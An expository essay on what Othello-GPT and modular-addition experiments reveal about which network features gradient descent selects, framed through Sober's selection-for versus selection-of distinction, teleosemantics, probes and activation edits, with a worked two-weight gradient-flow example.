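# Synthetic-world training experiments as tests of what network features are selected for

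## What is the difference between selection for a feature and selection of it?

Researchers use synthetic-world training experiments to study what neural networks learn. They choose a small system whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a toy programming language, and train a network to continue many sequences generated from it. They then look inside the trained network for patterns of activity that vary with the state of the system. Several teams have found such patterns, but it is less clear what the patterns show about training. Much of the difficulty involves a distinction that philosophers of biology draw between selection *for* a property and selection *of* it.

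The best-known of these experiments uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8x8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received a number for each square played, but never the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, and the researchers could read the position of the discs from its internal activity with few errors.

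So training kept something that correlates with the board. It is harder to say why, as the second move of a game shows. Othello starts with four discs in the centre, white on D5 and E4, black on D4 and E5 (the letters name rows). Black may open on C5, D6, E3 or F4. C5 and D6 both turn the disc on D5 black and leave White the same three replies, C4, C6 and E6. E3 and F4 turn the disc on E4 black instead, and White may then reply on D3, F3 or F5. A network will predict White's reply better if some part of it is active after C5 and D6 but not after E3 and F4. That part can be described equally well as a detector of a black disc on D5 or as a detector of two opening moves, because at this point in the game D5 is black exactly when Black opened on C5 or D6.

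The *world state* is the condition of the system that generates the sequences, here the arrangement of discs. A *surrogate* is a pattern in the moves themselves that agrees with the world state in the training data and could improve the network's predictions just as well. For example, "the first move was C5 or D6" is a surrogate for "D5 is black". Did training keep the detector because it tracks the disc, or because it tracks a surrogate?

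### The sorting toy

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated the distinction in 1984 with a child's toy. The toy is a closed container of balls, with a stack of disks inside whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) describes a version in which all the largest balls are red, all the medium ones yellow and all the smallest green. Shaking the toy the right way up sorts the balls by level, and only the green ones reach the bottom.

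Every ball at the bottom is both small and green, so there has been selection of small balls and selection of green balls. But the toy selects only for size, because the balls got through the holes by being small and their colour had no effect.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection of a trait as individuals with the trait having higher average fitness than individuals without it. There is selection for a trait, on Sober's definition, if and only if having the trait causes organisms in the population to survive and reproduce better. If all and only the small balls are green, selection of small balls is also selection of green balls. But there can be selection for being small without selection for being green, because being small can cause something that being green does not. In the standard biological example, hearts both pump blood and make thumping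 noises. The two traits occur in the same organisms, so there was selection of both, but there was selection only for pumping, because the noise did not help organisms survive and reproduce.

In a network, there is selection for a property of a feature when training keeps the feature because it has that property. There is selection of everything that comes with the feature, including properties that didn't cause training to keep it.

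"For" can also be read counterfactually. A large green ball would have stayed at the top, and a small ball of another colour would have fallen to the bottom. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, treats such conditionals as a method for finding out which property was the cause, which seems right. For Sober, too, a claim about selection is about what actually happened, and experiments that separate the properties help to uncover it. For example, when two genes always occur together in nature, a geneticist can knock out each one alone, then both, and compare how the organisms fare.

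The causal and counterfactual readings of "selection for" can disagree. Sober concedes that cases with more than one sufficient cause are a problem for any simple rule that derives counterfactuals from causes. If a network has two features that are each sufficient for some prediction, deleting either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so a naive test would count neither as a cause. The counterfactual test also requires properties that can vary separately, as a ball's size and colour can. Artiga points out that no ball can be red without being coloured, so no ball can be used to test the difference between selection for redness and selection for colour.

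Sober openly stipulates which end of the toy counts as winning, and that determines whether it selects for being small or for being large. In nature, survival and reproduction determine what counts as winning, and the obvious counterpart in a network is the error score that training lowers. Luque (2016) objects in *From Toys to Games* that the toy only filters balls and never copies them, whereas populations evolve by copying. Luque replaces it with a screen game in which a blue ball leaves two copies of itself per generation and a red ball leaves one. Blue takes over although no ball ever disappears, and there is still selection for colour and none for size. Training a single network involves neither a filter nor a population of copies, so whether it counts as selection needs a separate argument.

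Sober wrote both papers against Jerry Fodor, who rejected the idea that evolutionary theory can appeal to selection for one of two traits that always occur together. In the later paper, Sober was also responding to Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who had joined Fodor in making the argument.

### Frogs, flies and function

Some philosophers use the distinction to explain meaning as well as traits. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, which is usually what past selection favoured it for doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) motivates these theories by showing how functions allow for error. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. Similarly, a mental state whose function is to occur when a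 cat is present is wrong when a small fox triggers it. If the state instead represented whatever caused it, it would mean "cat or small fox", and neither this state nor any other could ever be wrong.

Finding a state that varies with the environment therefore does not settle what, if anything, the state represents. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that, on teleosemantics, the mechanism that produces the state must also have the right history of selection, and other parts of the system must use the state in the right way.

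Most of the argument has centered on the example of the leopard frog. When something small and dark moves across the frog's field of vision, a state in its brain switches on and its tongue shoots out. In the frog's natural surroundings, these objects are often flies. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) sets out the main candidates for what the state represents: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. The choice determines when the frog is in error. For example, the frog will also snap at an airgun pellet fired past it. It has misrepresented the pellet if the state represents flies, but not if the state represents small, dark, moving objects.

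Following the philosopher Karen Neander, Bergman arranges the candidates in an "in order to" series: the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Theorists disagree about which of these the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan says food, because that is what the tongue-snapping mechanism needs to succeed as it did in the frog's ancestors. Neander says something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system can respond to those features, while nutritional value has no effect on its eye.

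Many teleosemanticists have used Sober's distinction to argue that the frog's detector was selected for tracking flies. They reason that the detector would not have evolved if dark specks had not been flies, and that frogs would have evolved a detector of red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. In *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction*, Goode and Griffiths (1995) objected that by the same logic the frog represents "something fitness-enhancing", since if flies had not improved the frog's fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. Artiga adds that every animal would then represent the same thing all the time.

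Goode and Griffiths attribute the mistake to confusing levels of explanation. On their view, being a fly and being fitness-enhancing don't compete, just as being red and being coloured don't. Artiga disagrees, since there could be flies that did a frog no good, and argues that the frog argument runs the wrong test. With the toy, one changes a ball's colour and asks whether the same result follows. In the frog argument, one changes the flies but also lets the detector change, from specks to triangles, which removes the thing that needed explaining. The cases also differ because the balls' green colour had no effect on the result, while the flies' darkness and food value both helped ancestral frogs to survive. Both therefore belong in the explanation of why frogs have the detector. Sober's distinction separates causes from properties that merely accompany them, but doesn't rank several causes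 that all contributed.

Artiga's point seems correct, and it leaves two ways to understand the Othello detector. The disc and the pair of opening moves might be related like colour and size, with only one of them contributing to success. Or they might be related like the food and the dark speck, as two stages of a single causal route to success. In that case both would pass Sober's test, and we would need a further principle to choose between them.

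That second possibility raises the distinction between *proximal* causes, which reach a system directly, and *distal* causes, which lie further back. For the frog, the pattern of light on its retina is proximal and the fly is distal. For the Othello network, the list of moves is proximal and the board is distal, because in the process that generates the games, the position of the discs determines which moves are legal and so which can appear next in the list. Bergman observes that theories which favour whatever triggers a state tend to pass over the dark speck and pick out the retina, which few people would accept as what a frog sees. Philosophers still disagree about how to avoid this result, for both frogs and networks.

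A network has no ancestors in the sense that a frog does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this about large language models, and suggests that the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of the theory can help because it depends less on evolution. On Shea's account, several processes can stabilise a behaviour and so give it a function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists them as natural selection, contribution to the persistence of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. Training a network on prediction looks most like learning from feedback. The Encyclopedia also records proposals by David Papineau and Fred Dretske that learning can ground functions, and one by Justin Garson that selection should include cases in which some things persist and others do not, even if nothing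 reproduces.

### What happens inside the network

The Othello network is a small GPT, the same general design as the language models behind chatbots. It processes sequences of items called *tokens*. There are 60 possible tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares start full. The token for A4 is number 4 and the token for H6 is number 58. The network starts with random values for all the tokens, so any information about which squares are neighbours has to come from the games. Its task is *next-token prediction*, which means assigning a probability to each of the 60 possible next moves, given the moves so far.

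The *loss* measures how badly a prediction went, as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the move that came next. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), each next move in the training games is a uniform choice among the legal ones. A network that ignores Black's opening can do no better than to give each of White's six possible replies a probability of 1/6, for a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. A network with the detector from the opening example can give 1/3 to each of the three legal replies, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The detector therefore reduces the loss by ln 2 under either description of what it detects.

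Training lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each weight *w* the training program calculates how the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over millions of games. The loss is a function of tokens and probabilities, and no term in it stands for a disc.

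As the trained network processes a game, it produces *activations*, the intermediate results of its calculation. The Othello network has eight layers and produces 512 numbers per move after each one. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, such as a direction in that 512-dimensional space, that varies with some property of the input or of its source. A pattern can be a feature whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

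To find features, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from the activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white, and checked the predictions against the true board, which a simple program can compute from the moves. Always predicting "empty" gives an error rate of 47% on their data. Linear probes on a network with random, untrained weights had error rates between 26.7% and 28.9%, depending on the layer, because even random weights pass on some information about which moves occurred. A trained network should therefore be compared with an untrained one under the same kind of probe. With a more flexible, nonlinear probe, the error at the seventh layer was 26.2% for the untrained network and 1.7% for the one trained on random games.

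A low error still leaves open whether the network uses the information. An *activation intervention* tests this by changing the activations of a trained network and recording what happens to its output. Li and colleagues picked a square, for instance one with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations until the probe read black there. The adjustment is gradient descent once more, applied this time to the activations *x* while the weights stay fixed:

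*x*′ ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, *B*′ is the board with the one square changed, *L* measures the mismatch between them, and α is again a step size. They repeated the change at each following layer because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board from earlier in the calculation. They then compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Agreement is good evidence that the probed pattern affects the predictions.

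This is evidence about the finished network, however. Sober makes the same distinction for organisms. A biologist can stop a present-day heart from pumping and see what follows, but which traits selection favoured is a question about a past population. A *training intervention* gives more direct evidence about that history. The experimenter changes the data, the objective or the gradient during training, then looks at which features form.

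### Why researchers build the world themselves

These experiments bear on an older argument about language models. Sceptics suspect that a network that predicts text well may have learned only *surface statistics*, regularities among tokens that can be stated without mentioning the world the text describes, such as which word tends to follow which. Others think that such networks build a *world model*, internal structure that encodes the states of a domain and how they change. Authors differ on how much that requires. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, so that changes in the world correspond to changes in its representation. Ordinary text is poorly suited to settling the argument because nobody has a record of the world states behind a billion web pages, or a complete set of rules by which those states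 gave rise to sentences.

With Othello, the experimenter knows both the true state of the game and the training distribution. The true board is known at every move, so the probe's output can always be checked against it. The rules determine which moves would be legal from any position, including positions that no legal game can reach, and Li and colleagues used a thousand of those in their interventions. They also knew the training distribution because they generated it. They could remove every game that opens on C5, a quarter of the game tree, and test the network on games it had no chance to memorise. Their second data set, about 140,000 games between human players, offers less control because those players were trying to win, and nobody can write down the rule by which they chose their moves.

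Full knowledge of the training distribution matters most for questions about selection. If someone proposes a surrogate for the board state, the experimenter can check whether and how often the two differed in training. A rough surrogate will eventually differ from the board, and a new legal game can then expose the difference, but no legal game can expose an exact surrogate. In Othello, the complete list of moves determines the position, so for every fact about the discs, some pattern in the tokens, perhaps a very complicated one, agrees with it in all legal games. Sober could separate size from color by painting a small ball red. To separate an opening move of C5 from a black disc on D5, an experimenter would have to change the starting position or the rules, and the network has had no training on such a game.

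## Does gradient descent select for anything?

There are good reasons to doubt that gradient descent selects anything. We assume that it does when we ask whether training kept the Othello network's detector because it tracks discs or because it tracks moves.

One reason to doubt it is that training has no population. The other sets of weights it could have produced never exist alongside the actual one. Useful weights also don't copy themselves; training just changes their values. And the variation isn't blind, because gradient descent makes only changes that should reduce the loss, whereas mutations arise whether or not they will help the organism. By this reasoning, training is like filing a key until it turns in a lock, rather than selecting a key that fits from a box.

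Whether variation is blind matters less than it seems to, because random changes with rejection can take a network's weights along the same average path as gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) analyses a single network whose weights change at random, where the training program accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on the loss. If the changes are very small, the average over many runs is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a change and β measures how strictly the program rejects changes that raise the loss. The random changes favour no direction, but the program rejects more of those that raise the loss, so on average the remaining changes lower it. The same facts about the data therefore determine the average path in both cases.

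*Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a more general result by Frank, who gives natural selection and gradient descent a single formula:

Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

The change in a population's traits or a network's weights can be written as Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ, where *f* is a force (such as the slope of fitness or of the loss), *M* is a metric that sets how strongly each direction responds to the force, *b* is a bias, and ξ is noise. But the formula also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating, which few people would call selection, so fitting it doesn't settle whether gradient descent selects for anything.

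In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) instead removes populations and copying from the definition. On this account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states persist longer than others, and each state persists about as long as the states shortly before it. Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random sample of the training data at each step, meets all three conditions. The weights change quickly far from the minimum, where the gradients are large, and slowly near it, so states near the minimum persist longer. Arthur considers the objection that the changes are biased towards improvement, and replies that breeders also control the variation in their animals and we still call that selection. Sober's toy, a sieve, would not meet the conditions because it never generates new variants.

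The randomness seems unnecessary, though. Training on all the data at every step would take the weights along nearly the same path without any randomness. Also, Arthur's conditions apply to the state of the whole network. They may explain why we find it in a low-loss state, but not which property of a feature helped reduce the loss.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) looks for the variation inside the network. Random starting weights contain many patterns, and gradient descent strengthens those that reduce the error and weakens the others. This is the most promising version, because the features of a single network compete with each other. It also resembles a theory of function that philosophers have developed for the brain.

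### Retention without copying

Most neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one of a newborn kitten's eyes for a few months, most of these neurons come to respond only to the other eye, and they stay that way after the eye is uncovered. The connections from the open eye must drive out those from the closed one, rather than the closed eye's connections withering from disuse alone, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps its two-eyed neurons.

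Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses this case to argue that selection can create functions without reproduction. Synapses, the connections between neurons, do not reproduce, but the brain keeps some and eliminates others. Garson defines a trait's function as whatever it did that helped it multiply, or just persist, better than others in its population. On this definition, the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because doing so is why they outlasted the others. Philosophers tie functions to natural selection because a history of selection explains why a trait exists, distinguishes its function from its lucky side effects, and leaves room for malfunction. Garson argues that retention can also create functions, because a history of retention does the same three things.

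The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objects that selection requires reproduction. Someone who weighs two hypotheses and discards one has sorted them, but neither hypothesis has reproduced. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, reply that the requirement is arbitrary, and describe a rat with two competing synapses. The rat lives among edible red things and inedible blue things. One synapse makes the rat feed when it sees red, and the other when it sees blue. Only the first brings food, so the brain keeps it and eliminates the second. The surviving synapse has the function of causing the rat to feed.

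Garson and Papineau acknowledge that teleosemanticists would disagree about whether this synapse's activity represents edible things or red ones. The competition between the synapses explains why one beat the other, but it can't settle this question. Every red thing the rat met was edible, so "responds to red things" and "responds to edible things" are both true of the winner. The Othello detector raises the same problem. Even if it outcompeted every rival feature, we still wouldn't know whether it won by tracking discs or by tracking moves.

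Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, doesn't count every process that strengthens a connection as selection. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another, but this alone doesn't create a function. On this account, the brain must reinforce one synapse over another, and the two must affect each other's chances of lasting. Without these conditions, a hard rock on a beach might have the function of being hard, because it erodes more slowly than a soft one. The rocks don't form a population, because what happens to one doesn't affect the others. Garson doesn't require the competing synapses to have arisen at random, so the fact that gradient descent isn't blind doesn't rule it out as selection on this theory.

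The theory fits a network's features better than its weights. Gradient descent never eliminates a weight, so the Othello network has as many after training as before, but a feature can vanish when the weights that produce it shrink or change. A feature would have a function if it outlasted its rivals because of something it did to reduce the loss. This extends the theory beyond Garson's own use of it, which covers biological functions and not artefacts, but the parity argument doesn't seem to depend on what the competitors are made of.

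Shea's account of function in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) does not require rivals. An output gains a "stabilised function" if learning from feedback has systematically made the system more disposed to produce it, and the system need not be an organism. In one of Shea's examples, a person learns to press a different key for each of two pictures because correct presses earn points. For the Othello network, the output is a set of probabilities and the feedback is the next move. The network may never have produced the right probabilities before feedback pushed it towards them, but Shea allows for this, since an outcome close to the target can make the target itself more likely next time.

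Shea attaches stabilised functions only to the outputs of whole systems, so the Othello network's predictions could have such a function but its disc detector could not. The detector would matter because it helps explain how the network makes those predictions. Shea also holds that an association which has not yet influenced behaviour has only a vague function, inherited from the learning mechanism that formed it. A feature that never influenced the network's predictions would therefore gain no specific function from training. Other philosophers' theories have also been applied to artificial networks. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reports some success in applying teleosemantics to them, and also cites Buckner and Piccinini.

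### Two inputs for one target

Neither theory tells us when training can separate a property from its surrogate. A network with two weights is small enough to work this out exactly. Let *x*₁ be a fact about the world and *x*₂ its surrogate, and let the target *y* equal *x*₁. The network predicts

*ŷ* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Both inputs have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is *r*. If the loss is half the mean squared error, then

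*L* = ½[(1 − *w*₁)² − 2*r*(1 − *w*₁)*w*₂ + *w*₂²]

With a small learning rate, gradient descent closely follows a smooth path called the gradient flow, along which each weight changes at the rate −∂*L*/∂*w*:

d*w*₁/d*t* = (1 − *w*₁) − *r w*₂

d*w*₂/d*t* = *r*(1 − *w*₁) − *w*₂

Each right-hand side is the average product of an input and the remaining error, so a weight grows when its input varies with whatever error is left. Adding and subtracting the equations gives one for the sum of the weights, *s* = *w*₁ + *w*₂, and one for their difference, *d* = *w*₁ − *w*₂:

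d*s*/d*t* = (1 + *r*)(1 − *s*)

d*d*/d*t* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)

Both weights start at zero, so the solution is

*w*₁ = 1 − ½exp(−(1 − *r*)*t*) − ½exp(−(1 + *r*)*t*)

*w*₂ = ½exp(−(1 − *r*)*t*) − ½exp(−(1 + *r*)*t*)

If *r* = 1, the difference stays at zero and both weights rise to ½. The network then predicts *y* perfectly, but it would also do so with any other weights that add up to 1, including 0 on *x*₁ and 1 on the surrogate. Nothing in the data favours *x*₁, even though *y* is defined as *x*₁.

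Now let *r* = 0.98. If the inputs are always +1 or −1, they differ in one example in a hundred. The sum of the weights and their difference both approach 1, with time constants of 1/(1 + *r*), or about 0.5, for the sum and 1/(1 − *r*), or 50, for the difference.

| Time | *w*₁ | *w*₂ (surrogate) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.0044 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0007 |
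| 200 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |

By time 3 the loss has fallen by 99%, and the surrogate has almost as much weight as *x*₁. The surrogate's weight then decays towards zero, but this takes far longer than all the earlier training because so little loss remains. If a researcher stopped training when the loss curve looked flat, the network would rely on both inputs about equally, even though the data contained enough evidence to separate them.

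If the inputs disagreed in only one example in ten thousand, the time constant would be 5,000, or 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Real networks have more layers and often use optimisers that speed up learning in slow directions, so these figures don't carry over directly. But if someone proposes a surrogate for the board state, we still need to show that the two differed often enough in training, and that training went on for long enough, for the difference to affect the weights.

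The example also shows a difference between Garson's account and Shea's. The equation for *w*₁ contains *w*₂, because each weight is adjusted according to the error that the other leaves. After time 3, *w*₁ grows almost exactly as fast as *w*₂ shrinks, which is the kind of competition that Garson has in mind. But if *r* = 0, neither weight affects the other: *w*₁ rises to 1 and *w*₂ stays at zero. The two weights then do not form a population by Garson's criterion, so the network's reliance on *x*₁ has no function, even though the network succeeds only because of it. This seems the wrong result, and Shea's account avoids it because feedback can stabilise an output without competition.

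### Which circles survive

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies competing features in networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime *p*. The network represents each number as a list of 128 values, its embedding, and passes two embeddings through two layers of 100 neurons each. Networks that solve the task arrange the numbers in circles. In the circle of frequency *k*, the number *t* sits at the point (cos(2π*kt*/*p*), sin(2π*kt*/*p*)). For *p* = 59 there are 29 such circles, which differ only in the order of the numbers around them. Before training, the random embedding contains traces of all 29, but only three to five remain afterward.

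To find out which circles survive, the researchers fixed the starting embedding and varied the data and the other starting weights. Across 10 embeddings, with 50 runs each, a circle's initial strength correlated with its survival rate at 0.85. When they changed the strength of individual circles before training, those much stronger than the rest survived nearly every time, and those much weaker rarely did. Early growth also mattered. A linear classifier using both initial strength and early growth separated survivors from the other circles with 83.8% accuracy.

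In Sober's terms, there was selection for initial strength. Circles in general may have survived because they help with addition, but one circle outlasted another largely because it began stronger, not because it tracked the numbers better. The two-weight network behaves the same way at *r* = 1. If its weights start at 0.3 and 0, the difference between them stays at 0.3, and they end at 0.65 and 0.35.

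Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the circles with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In these equations, a species' growth depends on the sizes of the populations and on products of those sizes. The equations fitted the data almost perfectly, but they had too many free parameters, and errors built up when the researchers used them to compute a whole trajectory. A simpler linear system worked better:

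d**x**/d*t* = **Ax** + **b**

Here **x** lists the strengths of the circles, the matrix **A** gives the effect of each circle on the growth of the others, and **b** is a constant. Some pairs of circles hindered each other, and some helped each other. The circles also had to cooperate, since the network failed when all but one were removed and needed three to bring the loss close to zero. However, the good fit is only weak evidence of an ecology because, as Ding and colleagues point out, theory already leads us to expect roughly linear dynamics in sufficiently wide networks.

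Later work looked at the contest inside single neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron started with a random mixture of 11 frequencies and ended with one. For a simplified version of the network with small starting weights, they derived how the strength of frequency *k* grows in a neuron's input weights (α) and output weights (β):

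dα*ₖ*/d*t* ≈ 2*p* α*ₖ* β*ₖ* cos *Dₖ*

dβ*ₖ*/d*t* ≈ *p* α*ₖ*² cos *Dₖ*

*Dₖ* measures how far the two sets of weights are out of phase, and it shrinks during training. A frequency grows faster if it starts strong and nearly in phase, and its growth speeds up as it gets stronger.

No other frequency appears in these equations, so early in training the frequencies grow at their own rates without affecting one another. Garson discusses a similar case in biology, in which two strains of bacteria share a test tube with unlimited resources and one divides faster. Biologists would normally call this natural selection, but by Garson's definition the strains are not a population, because neither affects the other. Garson accepts this as a drawback of the definition. The early growth of the frequencies would not count as selection for the same reason. Selection in Garson's sense could begin only when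 the weights had grown enough for one frequency to change the error that the others respond to.

### Features that come along for free

A feature can also be present in a trained network without having been selected for, most simply because it was there at the start. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. The networks did sharply better once the embedding had more dimensions than there were numbers to add. With that many dimensions, a random embedding almost certainly contains every circle exactly, meaning that some linear projection shows it. A linear probe could therefore find perfect circles in an untrained embedding. Training may have selected later layers for their use of the circles, but it cannot have produced the circles.

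Other features come from the architecture. The neurons in He and colleagues' network apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU is half *x* plus half |*x*|. When the researchers replaced ReLU with |*x*| after training, accuracy stayed at 100%, but when they replaced it with *x*, accuracy fell to 4.1%, about the rate of guessing among 23 answers. The linear half of each neuron's response contributed nothing to the task and was there only because the designers had chosen ReLU.

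ReLU also affects the weights. When a neuron started with only frequency 1, small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5 appeared in its input weights during training. Gradient descent increased them, so they may have reduced the loss slightly. But the theory in He et al. for a quadratic activation predicts that a neuron will keep its single frequency, which suggests that the extra frequencies come more from ReLU than from addition.

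*Weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can remove features or preserve them. Ding and colleagues found that all the circles survived without weight decay, and that fewer survived as they increased it. The network trained by He and colleagues fitted its training examples early on, but weight decay was still pruning the losing frequencies thousands of steps later. In the two-weight network, weight decay preserves the surrogate. Two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1, so penalizing squared weights spreads the prediction over both inputs. With *r* = 0.98 and a penalty of 0.01(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), the weights settle at about 0.75 and 0.25 and stay there.

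Finally, a feature can share its weights with a useful one. Suppose a network needs the difference between two quantities and stores each quantity in its own neuron. Training keeps both neurons because a later layer subtracts one from the other. A linear probe can then read the sum as easily as the difference, even if nothing in the network adds the two quantities.

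## What do models trained on Othello games show?

To predict legal moves in Othello, a network has to track discs that change colour far from the latest move. A move can trap discs along a row, a column or a diagonal, or along several lines at once. Suppose Black has a disc on A1 and White has discs on A2 to A7. A black disc on A8 then turns all six white discs black, including the one on A2. In another game, the same move might turn discs on a diagonal and leave row A unchanged. The colour of the disc on a square therefore depends on both the earlier moves and their order.

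Other parts of the game are easier. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied once its token has appeared in the list. Although the colours depend on the whole game, a move is legal if a single straight line runs from the empty square through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. Each playable square has between 15 and 18 possible lines of this kind, counting every direction and length, and any one of them makes the move legal. A player with no legal move passes, but the list of moves doesn't show the pass.

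### What a missing opening rules out

Before training, the top prediction of Li and colleagues' network was an illegal move 93.29% of the time. Training on random games cut this to 0.01%, and training on games between people cut it to 5.17%. It's hard to say why the network trained on human games did worse, because that data set was more than a hundred times smaller and the players were also trying to win.

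When Li and colleagues removed every game that opened on C5 from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have been looking up whole games.

The result also counts against the simple surrogate for a black disc on D5, "Black opened on C5 or D6", because this network could not have learned the C5 half. If the network had to guess among White's six candidate replies to an opening on C5, half its guesses would be illegal. Even if only a quarter of the test games opened on C5, these errors would add about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate over the 59 predictions in a game, ten times the total error that Li and colleagues measured.

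The test doesn't rule out more general surrogates. Players also reach C5 later in games that open elsewhere, so the network could have learned what usually happens to D5 when someone plays C5 and certain nearby squares are already full. Li and colleagues add that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some boards in the test may have occurred in training. The experiment shows that the network learned something that carries over between openings, but not whether it concerns discs or moves.

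### Editing the board

Nonlinear probes misread only 1.7% of squares in the network trained on random games, but at least 9.4% in the one trained on human games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board rather than read it from the network. The probe's high error on an untrained network shows that it can't compute the board from just any trace of the moves. But training might have put the moves into a form from which the probe could finish computing the board.

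Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to test whether it uses the information the probe reads. They got the best results when they began their edits at the fourth layer. In one example, the disc went back to its real colour in the layer after the first edit, and stayed changed only when they edited again. To score the outcome, they counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of the network's highest-ranked moves. They then added the number of illegal moves on that list to the number of legal moves missing from it.

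On 1,000 altered boards that a legal game could reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board. Its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same boards. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions.

This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. No sequence of moves leads to the unreachable boards, so the network can't be treating those edits as a switch to another game from its training data. But these boards are probably less unusual for the network than they sound, because legality depends on one line at a time, and a board that no game can reach may consist entirely of lines that occurred many thousands of times in training. The edits show that later layers combine the squares piece by piece and don't need to recognise whole boards.

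Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, the probability of a move depended almost entirely on the squares that made it legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too. This makes sense if training keeps whatever lowers the loss, because random moves are predictable only in being legal, while human players respond to the whole position. The two networks had the same design but different training data, so the comparison bears on why features form. However, the datasets differed in size as well as in style of play.

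### Mine and yours

Linear probes for black, white and empty squares had errors above 20% at every layer. A probe that could only distinguish empty squares from occupied ones would do about as poorly, because on average 47% of squares are occupied, and guessing their colours would give an error of 23.5%.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board accurately when each disc was labelled by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy on the same network, while one for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0%. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy.

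Some arithmetic explains the difference. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when

*m* = *ct*

is +1. Any two of these quantities determine the third, so a network that stores *m* and *t* has all the information about colour. But Black and White each move about half the time, so *m* on its own barely correlates with *c*, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives their product. A linear probe for colour will therefore fail even if the network stores *m* perfectly. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, which is apparently what Li and colleagues' probe did. So there was something to the worry that the probe was doing some of the work, but its share was one multiplication per square, and the network had already tracked the flips.

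Linear directions also make edits simpler. To change a disc from yours to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction *v* to the activations at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

The edited network made 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02 per board.

If you know whose turn it is, labeling discs "black" and "white" carries the same information as labeling them "mine" and "yours", so information alone can't explain why training produced the mine/yours code. A likely explanation is that this code is what the network needs to predict the next move. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of mine and yours, so one set of neurons can serve for both. With black and white, the network would need two sets or an extra step. If this explanation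 is right, training selected for a relation between a disc and the player about to move. The feature doesn't follow a lasting property of the disc, because a disc that isn't flipped still changes between mine and yours every turn. Testing this hypothesis would require making the black/white code equally convenient and seeing whether training still produced the mine/yours code.

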